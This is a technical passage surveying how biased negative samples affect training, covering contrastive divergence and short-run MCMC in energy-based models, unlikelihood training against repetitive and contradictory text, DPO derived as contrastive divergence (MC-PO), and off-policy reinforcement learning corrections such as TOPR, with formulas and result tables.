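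Decelle and colleagues repeated the random-start training with chains of up to 10,000 steps. Machines trained for long enough produced their best samples after about as many sampling steps as were used in training, and the samples got worse after that. They saw this pattern in all nine of their datasets and describe it as the machine memorising the length of its training chains. That length can be inferred from the point at which the samples are best, although the weights don't record it explicitly.

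Mixing slows as training proceeds, so longer training chains only delay the problem. It appeared after about 1,000 updates with 10-step chains and after about 100,000 updates with 10,000-step chains.

Convergence can be tested by starting some chains from random pixels and others from the data, then running both to see whether their samples come to agree. For well-trained CD-10 machines they never did, so the chains had not converged. Agreement alone is not enough, because chains can agree on a distribution that differs from the data. In the one-dimensional example, both kinds of chain soon agree on a standard deviation of 0.46, so the result also has to be compared with the data.

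### The missing gradient term

The contrastive divergence update ignores how changing the weights affects where the next chain ends up. Hinton left this term out of the gradient because it is hard to compute and seemed negligible in practice, and nearly everyone did the same. In *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the missing term while training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The term was large enough to matter, and its size relative to the usual gradient stayed about the same throughout training.

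The contrastive loss rewards high energy in the negative samples. One way to achieve this is to shape the energy so that a chain of fixed length has trouble getting down to the low regions, which makes sampling worse without making the model better. To counteract this, Du and colleagues added the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta}[E(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta}[\log q_\theta(y)],$$

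where $q_\theta$ is the distribution of the samples at the end of the chain. The energy function is frozen here, so the gradient acts only by changing where the chain goes. The first part makes the chain reach lower energies, and the second keeps its samples varied. Since $\log q_\theta$ is unknown, they estimated variety from each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples. They also followed the gradient back through only the last step of the chain. With 60-step chains, all this added about 20 per cent to the computation.

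The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of a trained classifier's activations on generated and real images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 53.8 to 32.7 with the first part of the loss and to 25.1 with both parts. Training was unstable without the loss, so part of the gain came from being able to train for longer. These figures therefore do not measure the bias by itself.

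It is also debatable whether the added loss is the missing term. Hinton's objective subtracts the divergence between the chain's distribution and the model's, so the exact gradient would push the two apart, whereas the added loss pulls them together. The loss makes more sense as a penalty on energies that are hard to sample. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) still use it in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* and call it a regulariser.

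Du and colleagues also ran 1,000 steps of pure descent on the energy, which leads to some of the model's most probable images. Their model still produced natural-looking pictures, while the model from *Implicit Generation* ended in strange colours and textures. Their model also used random changes, such as flips and blurs, to help the chains move between modes, so the new loss may not fully explain the difference.

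### Keeping the sampler and discarding the energy

In a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) argue that a wrong energy need not matter if short chains make good pictures. They admit that the method learns "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but propose to keep the sampler and discard the energy as a model. A chain of $K$ steps from noise is then a generator with $K$ layers, and the energy is used only to steer it.

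They justify using the generator on the grounds that its samples match the data in the statistics that training compares. Unlike a converged chain, it can also turn one face smoothly into another as the starting noise gradually changes, because the chain does not mix and the noise largely determines the final image. On a dataset of celebrity faces, 100 steps gave an FID of 23, compared with 33 for DCGAN, a well-known generator of the time.

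Their results also confirm that shorter chains produce a steeper energy, as in the one-dimensional example. In a small model trained on CIFAR-10, lengthening the chains from 5 steps to 100 reduced the average slope of the energy from 7.8 to 0.5 and improved the FID from 213 to 64.

The argument is sound if you only want images and always generate them the same way. It does not justify other uses of the energy, such as judging whether an image is unusual or combining two models by adding their energies. Matching a set of averages also does not guarantee matching the whole distribution. Nijkamp and colleagues did not want to abandon energy-based models, and hoped short chains would eventually help train valid ones.

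### What has changed since 2025

The practical limits of 2019 no longer hold. Earlier energy-based models mostly worked on 32-by-32-pixel images or on less varied collections. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported one that generates varied 256-by-256-pixel photographs with an FID of 3.82 (lower is better). The best diffusion model in their comparison, which generates images by removing noise, scored 5.90 without guidance. With guidance, which uses extra computation to sharpen samples, diffusion models still do better than this energy-based model, and some score below 2.

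The new model computes energies on a compressed version of the image. Its training chains have only 40 steps, and nearly all of them continue from stored earlier samples. Lee and colleagues still call the resulting gradient biased, especially when the chain fails to reach the model's low-energy regions. They also tested longer chains after training. In the table, precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of the variety in real images that the model covers.

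| Sampling steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Running the chain past its training length now improves the images at first, a clear advance on the oversaturated images of 2019, but variety falls throughout the run. We can't tell from this whether the energy is right, because the noise is about 600 times weaker than the Langevin formula requires for the step size used. With so little noise, the chain is close to plain gradient descent, which tends to lose variety whether or not the energy is right.

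Lee and colleagues got more direct evidence, without running a chain, by using the energy to tell ordinary images from images of an unfamiliar kind. Its average score was 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for the best diffusion model. The energy is informative, but many unfamiliar images still get low energies.

In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) solved the training equations for a simple model trained with persistent chains, in the limit of many variables and including the feedback between the chain and the weights. Only infinitely fast sampling guarantees that the chain follows the model. At any finite speed, training can settle into a state quite different from the correct one, and the model can get worse as training continues. In one version of the problem, the chain ends up with no lasting resemblance to the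 main pattern in the data if sampling is slower than a critical speed. Persistent chains therefore reduce the bias only if they move fast enough compared with the weights.

Other researchers adjust the model to suit an imperfect sampler. Kubo and Goto (2025), in *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation*, use a fast sampler whose effective temperature is unknown, and adapt the model to a temperature they estimate during training. This kind of correction would fully fix the one-dimensional example, where dividing the 100-step energy by 4.8 gives exactly the right model. But an image model's slopes can be too steep in some places and too shallow in others, and a single temperature cannot correct both.

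Several recent methods avoid this sampling bias by learning the energy from prediction targets, much as diffusion models do, instead of from the model's own samples. But this also removes the training step in which the model's mistakes are found and their energy raised.

### Testing with a different sampler

Researchers found these errors when they ran the chains for longer, started them somewhere else or removed the noise. The errors did not show up in samples of the kind used in training, which were good because training had corrected the model at exactly those points.

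A language model has no chain to run for more steps, but a low rate of bad outputs under its training prompts and sampling settings is like a good picture at step 100. If training corrected the model only on the outputs those prompts and settings produce, a fair test has to use different ones.

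## Unlikelihood training against repetitive and contradictory text

Language models in 2019 often repeated themselves. When continuing a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, one model alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this repetition by training models to assign lower probability to repeated words.

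The loops came mostly from generating text without random sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and beam search keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one it finds. In greedy continuations from a model trained on Wikipedia articles, 43 per cent of the short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. Sampling randomly from the most probable words that together cover 90 per cent of the probability reduced this to about 1.5 per cent.

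Welleck and colleagues nevertheless blamed the training objective. Even when the preceding text was written by a human, the model's top choice for the next word was already among the previous 128 words in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for the actual next word. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most likely word tends to be a common one even if all the model's probabilities are right.

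### Penalising tokens and penalising continuations

The token-level version adds a penalty to ordinary training on human text. At each position $t$ the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the correct next token, $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty and $C_t$ is the set of negative candidates. Welleck and colleagues used a simple rule for this set: every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct one. Nobody has to label anything.

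The sequence-level version uses text the model generates. It takes the first 50 words of a training passage, has the model continue greedily for 100 words, and penalises each word that is part of a four-word sequence that appeared earlier in the continuation. About half the updates apply this penalty, and the rest are ordinary training.

The sequence-level version is closer to a negative phase because its negative samples come from the current model and follow text that the model has produced. The token-level version uses only human text as context, so it doesn't cover loops that start after the model has repeated itself once or twice. Contrastive divergence similarly fails to reach modes far from the training data.

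The match with negative-phase sampling is still loose. A greedy continuation is one highly probable text rather than a random sample, so the method is more like the mode-assisted training of Boltzmann machines. The penalty also applies only to words that a rule selects.

### How the push depends on the probabilities

Welleck and colleagues worked out the gradient for a single penalised token. If that token has probability $p_{\text{neg}}$, the correct token $p_*$ and some other token $p_i$, a training step changes their logits in proportion to

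$$\begin{aligned}
\text{penalised:}\quad & -(1+\alpha)\,p_{\text{neg}}\\
\text{correct:}\quad & 1 - p_* + \alpha\, p_*\,\tfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\\
\text{other:}\quad & -p_i\Big(1 - \alpha\,\tfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

When $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary training, which already lowers the wrong token's logit by $p_{\text{neg}}$ through the exact negative phase in the softmax. The penalty multiplies that decrease by $1+\alpha$ and raises the correct token's logit by an extra amount that grows with $p_{\text{neg}}$.

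Unlikelihood training lowers the logits of all the other tokens, as ordinary training does, when $p_{\text{neg}} < 1/(1+\alpha)$, and raises them when $p_{\text{neg}}$ is above that threshold. The table shows this for $\alpha = 1$, with a correct token at probability 0.2 and another token at probability 0.1.

| Probability of the penalised token | Push on penalised token | Push on correct token | Push on other token |
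|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.20 | +0.82 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1.40 | +1.27 | +0.13 |

These are changes in logits, and probabilities can behave differently. Suppose $\alpha = 4$, the penalised token has probability 0.2, and the correct token has almost all the rest. The other tokens' logits then stay the same, but their probabilities still fall because the correct token's logit rises.

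A very large $\alpha$ can even lower the correct token's probability. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) also warn of this in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*. Suppose $\alpha = 20$ and the correct token has probability 0.01, the penalised token 0.25 and a third token 0.74. The third token's logit rises about four times as fast as the correct one's, so the correct token becomes less likely. This is the squeezing effect again, and the likelihood term is too weak to prevent it.

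### The first results

The main experiments used a 16-layer model and Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Same, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
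| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Human text scored 0.6 per cent. The sequence-level penalty reduced repetition much more than the token-level one, even though it ran for only 1,500 updates at the end of training. One would expect this if it matters that the negative samples come from the model.

Crowdworkers comparing pairs of continuations preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary model in 41 of 50 comparisons. They preferred the model trained with only the token-level penalty in 17 of 30, which could be chance. When the ordinary model used random sampling, crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties 59 per cent of the time, which again was not a reliable difference. Language researchers preferred it in 30 of 36 comparisons. The original human text beat the model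 with both penalties in 46 of 72.

In a side experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the words in the model's greedy continuations, whether or not they were repeats. Repetition still fell from 43 to 25 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they penalised actual repeats. Penalising random words is close to a strict negative phase, since it lowers the probability of whatever the model produces and relies on ordinary training to raise the probability of good words again. Penalising 90 per cent of the words did not reduce greedy repetition.

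The rule also suppresses repetition too much. With random sampling, the model trained with both penalties repeated itself in 0.07 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for human text. People do repeat phrases, but the rule penalizes every repeat, and the ordinary updates did not fully correct for that.

The penalty also reduced repetition in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from 51 to 4 per cent. Perplexity improved from 20.8 to 18.5, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles brought it to 15.8, so the penalty harmed prediction more than a comparison with the original GPT-2 shows.

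### Copying, common words and contradictions

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the loss to chatbots by changing the rule for choosing candidates. One rule penalised phrases copied from the conversation or from background documents. In a task where the chatbot talks about a Wikipedia passage, this cut copying from 44 to 23 per cent, but repetition within the reply rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent because some of the probability had moved to that fault. The side effect is not inevitable, since the same rule reduced both faults in two other tasks. Penalising both at once kept both below their starting levels.

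Yang and colleagues later pointed out that such a rule is too broad when a good reply needs some words from the passage. They penalised only the passage word the model currently gives the highest probability, and made the penalty's weight fall with that probability. The share of replies that were mostly copied was 52 per cent after ordinary training, 25 per cent with the standard penalty and 22 per cent with theirs. It fell to 8 per cent only when they added a second loss on whole replies.

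Li and colleagues also dealt with the overuse of common words, and here they brought back the comparison with data that suppression usually lacks. They penalised each generated word in proportion to

$$p_{\text{model}} \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{human}}},$$

where the two probabilities are the word's overall frequencies in the chatbot's recent output and in human text. They applied no penalty to words that the chatbot used too rarely, so the push stops once a word is no more common than it should be. The most frequent words fell from 49 to 40 per cent of the output, exactly the human share, at the strongest setting. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4, and the rarest words still made up only 7 per cent of the output instead of 10. Most of the freed probability had gone to words of medium frequency.

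No simple rule can find contradictions, so Li and colleagues used sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is unrelated. They trained normally on the consistent pairs and penalised every token of the contradictory replies.

The ordinary chatbot was very bad at this task. After a speaker had said they did not like running, it gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, which means it assigned a slightly higher probability to the contradiction. After unlikelihood training, the perplexity of "I love running" was 226.9 and that of "I despise running" was 9.4. Over the whole test set, the perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. When the chatbot had to choose between an unrelated reply and a contradictory one, it picked the unrelated one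 18 per cent of the time before the training and 78 per cent after it.

The negative samples were sentences the chatbot hadn't written, but their perplexity of 12.5 means that the chatbot already gave them a fairly high probability, which the penalty could then reduce. The gain was smaller in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5 and the choice of unrelated replies rose from 37 to 70 per cent. All these tests score sentences that someone else wrote, so they don't measure how often the chatbot contradicts itself when it writes freely.

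### Penalised tokens that rise

With several candidates at once, the penalties can work against each other. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that the penalty part of the loss changes the logit of candidate $c$ by

$$-\alpha\, p_c \Big(1 - \sum_{c' \neq c} \frac{p_{c'}}{1-p_{c'}}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the other candidates. Suppose two earlier words have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. At $\alpha = 1$ the penalty lowers the first by 0.53 and raises the second by 0.05, though the second is also on the list. Suppressing the first word lifts every other logit, and for a weak candidate this lift outweighs its own penalty.

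Jiang and colleagues also object that the penalty always raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, meaning tokens neither correct nor on the list. Both objections are right for the penalty alone, but ordinary training runs alongside it and lowers the logits of all wrong tokens. At $\alpha = 1$, a candidate's logit therefore rises overall only if the sum in the formula exceeds 2, as it does when another candidate has more than two thirds of the probability. This is common in a loop, where the model is nearly certain of the next word.

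Adding up the candidates' probabilities before taking the logarithm removes the first problem. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) does this in a system that translates sentences into a formal language. Its penalty is $-\log(1-m)$, where $m$ is the total probability of the tokens that the grammar forbids at that point. The gradient with respect to each forbidden token's logit is exactly that token's probability, so training lowers the logit by an amount proportional to that probability, regardless of how the rest is divided among other tokens. But the system checks only the 32 most likely tokens, so the penalty treats a forbidden token ranked 33rd as an ordinary token and slightly raises its logit.

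Jiang and colleagues used a different loss, which raises the correct token's logit relative to those of the penalised tokens and leaves all other logits alone. On the smallest GPT-2, repetition under greedy decoding was 51 per cent before training, 34 per cent with the token-level penalty, 14 per cent with both unlikelihood penalties and 0.8 per cent with the new loss. Perplexity on long passages was about the same for all three methods. The new loss had a serious drawback on passages of 50 tokens, where perplexity rose from 26 to 64, compared with 27 for unlikelihood training. After the researchers excluded repetitive outputs, human judges had no clear preference between the new loss and unlikelihood training.

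They also found that unlikelihood training can destroy grammar. A learning rate ten times higher reduced repetition further, but the model produced strings such as "blind blind blind" among unrelated words. Even at the lower rate, the model had low confidence in every word towards the end of a continuation, which is the opposite of squeezing. In the earlier four-token example, penalising the favourite token raised all the others, and the sequence-level penalty mostly falls on favourite tokens. Repeated penalties of this kind make the distribution so flat that nonsense words can be chosen.

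### A reward in place of a list

Many faults, such as a toxic tone, do not depend on particular words, so a rule that lists the negative candidates is hard to write. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, replaced the list with a reward for the whole continuation, equal to one minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. They trained the model on this reward with policy gradients, using the batch average as the baseline.

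They tested the idea on repetition, where they could compare it with the rule. In one set-up with the smallest GPT-2, repetition under greedy decoding was 5.5 per cent with the sequence-level penalty, 2.2 per cent with the reward at its best setting and 0.7 per cent with both, at almost equal perplexity. When they sampled from the top three tokens instead, the reward alone did worse than the penalty (1.9 against 1.1 per cent).

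The policy-gradient formula assumes random samples, but Lagutin and colleagues trained on greedy continuations, which biases the gradient estimate. Random sampling had reduced repetition less when they tried it, probably because random samples contain few loops to learn from. Rewarding individual tokens also worked less well than giving the whole text one score.

### The loss in 2025 and 2026

Those early models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and their repetitive loops are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the unlikelihood loss, but much more cautiously, and more often to reduce mistakes in mathematical reasoning.

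Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on 50,000 correct solutions to which the models assigned low probability. A second variant also penalised 50,000 wrong solutions to which the models assigned high probability. Nearly all the improvement came from the correct solutions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.2 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 26.2 with the correct solutions alone and 25.6 with the penalty added. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 35.7, 38.8 and 37.0. After further reinforcement learning, the variant with the penalty scored 0.6 points higher than the one without it on the smaller model and the same on the larger one.

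Mu and colleagues had to set the weight of the penalty to 0.0001. Tripling it cut the small model's score on a 2024 competition from 35 to 27 per cent. They attribute this sensitivity to overly large gradients, and *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes exploding gradients when a penalised token is almost certain. The loss does go to infinity as that token's probability approaches 1, but the formulas above show that the push on the logits stays bounded. The penalised token's logit falls by at most $\alpha$, and the others together rise by the same amount.

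The other difficulty that Pei and colleagues raise explains this better. A wrong solution consists mostly of correct algebra, grammar and punctuation, and the model assigns the highest probability to these tokens. Since the push against a token is proportional to its probability, it is strongest on the parts that were right.

Newer methods therefore try to penalise only a few tokens. *Pivot-SD* (2026), a method for language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, applies the loss only at selected "pivot" tokens of failed answers. Pei and colleagues let the model solve a problem, then prompt it to write an instruction that would cause careless reasoning on that problem. They penalise a token only if this instruction makes it more likely, and they replace the loss with $1/(2-p)$. The push on the logit is then strongest at $p = 2/3$ and vanishes as $p$ approaches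 one. At $p = 0.99$ it is about a hundred times weaker than the push from the standard loss.

With reasoning mode off, this training raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion. It also needed a penalty for drifting from the reference model, because training collapsed after about 120 steps without it.

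Whether the method finds reasoning errors is less clear. By the researchers' own measure, it still gives style words 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight, on average, as words that matter to the task. Replacing the careless instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles also gave competitive results. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model used words that signal second thoughts, such as "Wait", about twice as often, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency not to settle on an answer too early.

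## Preference training as contrastive divergence, and the bias of borrowed samples

Developers who use the unlikelihood loss must choose which tokens to penalise, whereas a preference dataset supplies a rejected response for every prompt. The dataset's builders often pick that response by a rule of thumb, such as taking the lowest-rated one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a principled way to choose it in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*. They derived DPO as maximum-likelihood training of an energy-based model, with the rejected response as the negative sample.

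### The rejected response as an estimate of the partition function

DPO scores a response by its implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$. Chen and colleagues use this score to define a second model:

$$\tilde p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, \exp(\hat r(x,y))}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, \exp(\hat r(x,y')).$$

Here $\mu$ is a proposal distribution that is easy to sample from. If $\mu$ is the reference model and $\beta = 1$, then $\tilde p_\theta$ is the language model and $Z_\theta = 1$. For other choices of $\mu$ and $\beta$, $Z_\theta$ is generally an intractable sum over all responses.

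They treat the preferred response $y_w$ as data and minimise its negative log-likelihood. The gradient of this loss is

$$-\nabla_\theta \hat r(x,y_w) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \hat r(x,y)],$$

and its second term is a negative phase. Since $Z_\theta$ is the average of $\exp(\hat r)$ over $\mu$, one can estimate it from $M$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_M$. Chen and colleagues add the preferred response to that average, which gives the loss

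$$-\hat r(x,y_w) + \log\Big[e^{\hat r(x,y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}\Big].$$

When $M = 1$, this equals $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_1))$, which is the DPO loss. The rejected response is then a one-sample estimate of the partition function.

The original derivation of DPO reached the same formula from a model of how people choose between two answers, but it implies a different choice of rejected response. Under that model, the rejected response should be one that somebody judged worse. To estimate $Z_\theta$, it should be a typical sample, regardless of quality.

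### Choosing rejected responses by the current score

A single random draw from $\mu$ is a poor estimate when a few high-scoring responses make up most of $Z_\theta$. The method that Chen and colleagues propose, MC-PO, therefore chooses among several candidates:

1. Collect the candidates for a prompt, which count as draws from $\mu$.
2. Compute $\exp(\hat r)$ for each one under the current model.
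3. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to this number.
4. Use it as the rejected response in the loss above.

With enough candidates, the pick is close to a true sample from $\tilde p_\theta$, if $\mu$ can produce everything $\tilde p_\theta$ can. Chen and colleagues describe this as one step of contrastive divergence, with the chain starting at the preferred response. Such a chain may need thousands of steps to reach a distant mode in a Boltzmann machine, but MC-PO draws fresh candidates from $\mu$, so it can reach any response that $\mu$ can produce in one step. The bias comes from having few candidates and from responses that $\mu$ never produces.

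At the start of training the model equals its reference, so all the scores are zero and MC-PO picks candidates at random. The scores then separate slowly. The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, so a candidate becomes $e$ times as likely to be picked only after its probability, relative to the reference, has risen by a factor of $e^{100}$. For a 500-token response, that is an average rise of 22 per cent per token.

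MC-PO also uses the score twice, once to pick the response and once in DPO's weighting factor, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The table gives each candidate's average share of the downward push when the preferred response has a score of 1 and three candidates have scores of 1, 0 and −2.

| Rejected responses used | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in the loss | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
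| One picked at random (DPO) | 61.2% | 32.9% | 5.8% |
| One picked by score (MC-PO) | 83.2% | 16.5% | 0.4% |

The first row is the best estimate of the negative phase possible with these candidates. Random picking spreads the push too evenly across them, while MC-PO concentrates it too much on the highest-scoring one.

### What the win rates show

Chen and colleagues trained two models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from various language models. They used the top response as the preferred one, dropped the second to avoid near-ties, and chose the rejected response from the other five. They trained a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its own responses. A judge model compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. The table gives the percentage of wins, with the standard deviation over three runs.

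| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | AlpacaEval | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 30.86 ± 0.91 |
| | Arena-Hard | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 52.75 ± 2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 35.84 ± 0.31 |
| | Arena-Hard | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 63.77 ± 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 66.90 ± 0.74 |
| | Arena-Hard | 75.88 ± 0.79 | 76.71 ± 0.24 |

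MC-PO scores higher in every comparison, and its results vary less between runs. But some of its leads are small. For Llama-3.1-8B-SFT on AlpacaEval, its 2.1-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation of DPO's results.

It is less clear that MC-PO performs better because it estimates $Z_\theta$ more accurately. Using three random rejected responses instead of one should also improve the estimate, but it raised the AlpacaEval win rate only from 33.7 to 34.4. When responses were picked by score, using three instead of one raised the win rate from 35.8 to 37.4. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate did about as well as MC-PO when all five candidates were available, although it is not a sample from $\tilde p_\theta$. Always taking the lowest-scoring one gave poor results that varied a lot between runs. The gain may come from training against responses that the model has trouble telling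 apart from the preferred one.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of candidates from five to one, removing the best-ranked first. MC-PO got worse as the pool shrank, and with one candidate, every selection method gives the same result. This test changes the number and quality of candidates together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The most dramatic result came from using near-copies of the preferred responses, made by swapping two tokens, as the rejected responses. DPO's win rates fell to 1.1 per cent on AlpacaEval and 3.2 per cent on Arena-Hard. A near-copy and its original share nearly all their tokens, so lowering the probability of one can easily lower that of the other. When the near-copy was only one candidate in the pool, DPO with random picking scored 23.6 and 50.5 per cent, and MC-PO scored 29.0 and 58.1, still about six or seven points lower than with the clean pool.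 MC-PO scores responses relative to the reference model, so it does not screen out a garbled response just for being improbable.

An online version, which generates new responses from the current model three times during training, did even better on most of the benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 72.6 per cent on AlpacaEval and 77.7 per cent on Arena-Hard. Online DPO with random picking did equally well on AlpacaEval but scored 73.3 per cent on Arena-Hard.

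Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of online training with a theorem that the estimated gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is unbiased if the preferred response is itself a sample from $\tilde p_\theta$. The theorem supports this explanation less than it seems to, because the preferred response in the online method is the best of several samples, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If it were an ordinary sample from $\tilde p_\theta$, the two phases would cancel on average and the model would learn nothing.

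These numbers are weak evidence about safety. A win rate measures which of two answers a judge prefers on a few hundred ordinary requests. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers would probably not do so at all on such a benchmark, and even if it did, one lost comparison would barely change its score. Win rates also don't show which responses gained the probability that the rejected ones lost. MC-PO training misses some bad behavior too, because a bad response that only the trained model would write does not appear in a pool written by other models.

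### Preference data from other models

If the rejected response is a negative sample, borrowing it from another model should harm training somewhat. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) varied the sources of the preferred and rejected responses separately. DPO did best when both came from the model being trained.

They traced the harm to rejected responses that start out improbable. In their toy model, with four prompts and ten responses, a starting probability of 0.12 represented an on-policy response and 0.02 an off-policy one. They argue that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But a network adjusts logits, and converting from probabilities to logits multiplies the gradient by the same small probability, so the push on the logits stays bounded. The squeezing effect is a better explanation,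 since it is strongest when the penalised output is already unlikely.

The benefit of on-policy data also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the source of the data. Its results suggest that on-policy data helps mostly when answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The comparison replaces the preferred and rejected responses together, so it does not isolate the effect of the negative samples.

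On-policy negatives are not enough by themselves. *InCo-DPO* (2025) paired a preferred response from a stronger model with a rejected response from the model in training, and this did worse than using only the model's own responses. The paper suggests that always rejecting the model's own answer may distort the preferences, since that answer is sometimes the better one. Another possibility is that the model learns to recognise the stronger model's style, which separates every pair regardless of quality.

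With a fixed preference dataset, as with a short-run chain, the negative phase averages over the wrong distribution, but the mechanism differs. A short chain starts afresh at each update and moves downhill on the current energy, so its samples change as the model does. The responses in a fixed dataset stay the same, so more sampling steps would not help and new responses have to be generated.

### Old samples and negative rewards

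Reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own responses, but they go out of date when developers take many training steps on one batch. Suppose each response has a reward of +1 or −1 and comes from an older model $\mu$. Policy-gradient training that ignores the difference increases

$$\sum_{\text{good } y} \mu(y) \log p_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{\text{bad } y} \mu(y) \log p_\theta(y).$$

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that the second sum has no upper limit, so training can increase it forever by driving the probability of even one bad response towards zero. Fresh samples prevent this because a response rarely turns up again once it has become improbable. An old batch still contains the response, so training keeps lowering its probability.

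The TOPR method multiplies the push against a bad response by $\min(p_\theta(y)/\mu(y),\, 1)$ and leaves the push towards good responses at full strength. If the older model gave a wrong answer a probability of 1 in 100 and the current model gives it 1 in 10,000, the push is 100 times weaker. The push from an old batch therefore fades as the current model becomes less likely to give the bad responses, as it would automatically with fresh samples.

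Le Roux and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem from the original model and no penalty for drifting from the reference. Uncorrected training improved the model at first, but it then collapsed, and most of its final solutions did not state an answer in the required form. TOPR kept improving and beat DPO. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave much lower accuracy, so the incorrect solutions were useful as long as their influence could fade. The best results came when correct solutions had only 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight.

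Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the opposite emphasis. They leave out the correction and lower the baseline, which strengthens the push towards good responses and weakens the push against bad ones. With old samples, unlike fresh ones, the baseline changes where training ends up. For a model with one logit per response and a baseline $V$ below the sampler's average reward $V^\mu$, they proved that training converges to

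$$p(y) = \frac{\max\{\mu(y)(r(y) - V) - \tau,\ 0\}}{V^\mu - V},$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are two correct answers with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, so the sampler's average reward is 0.8.

| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After training, $V = 0$ | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
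| After training, $V = 0.6$ | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After training, $V = 0.7$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
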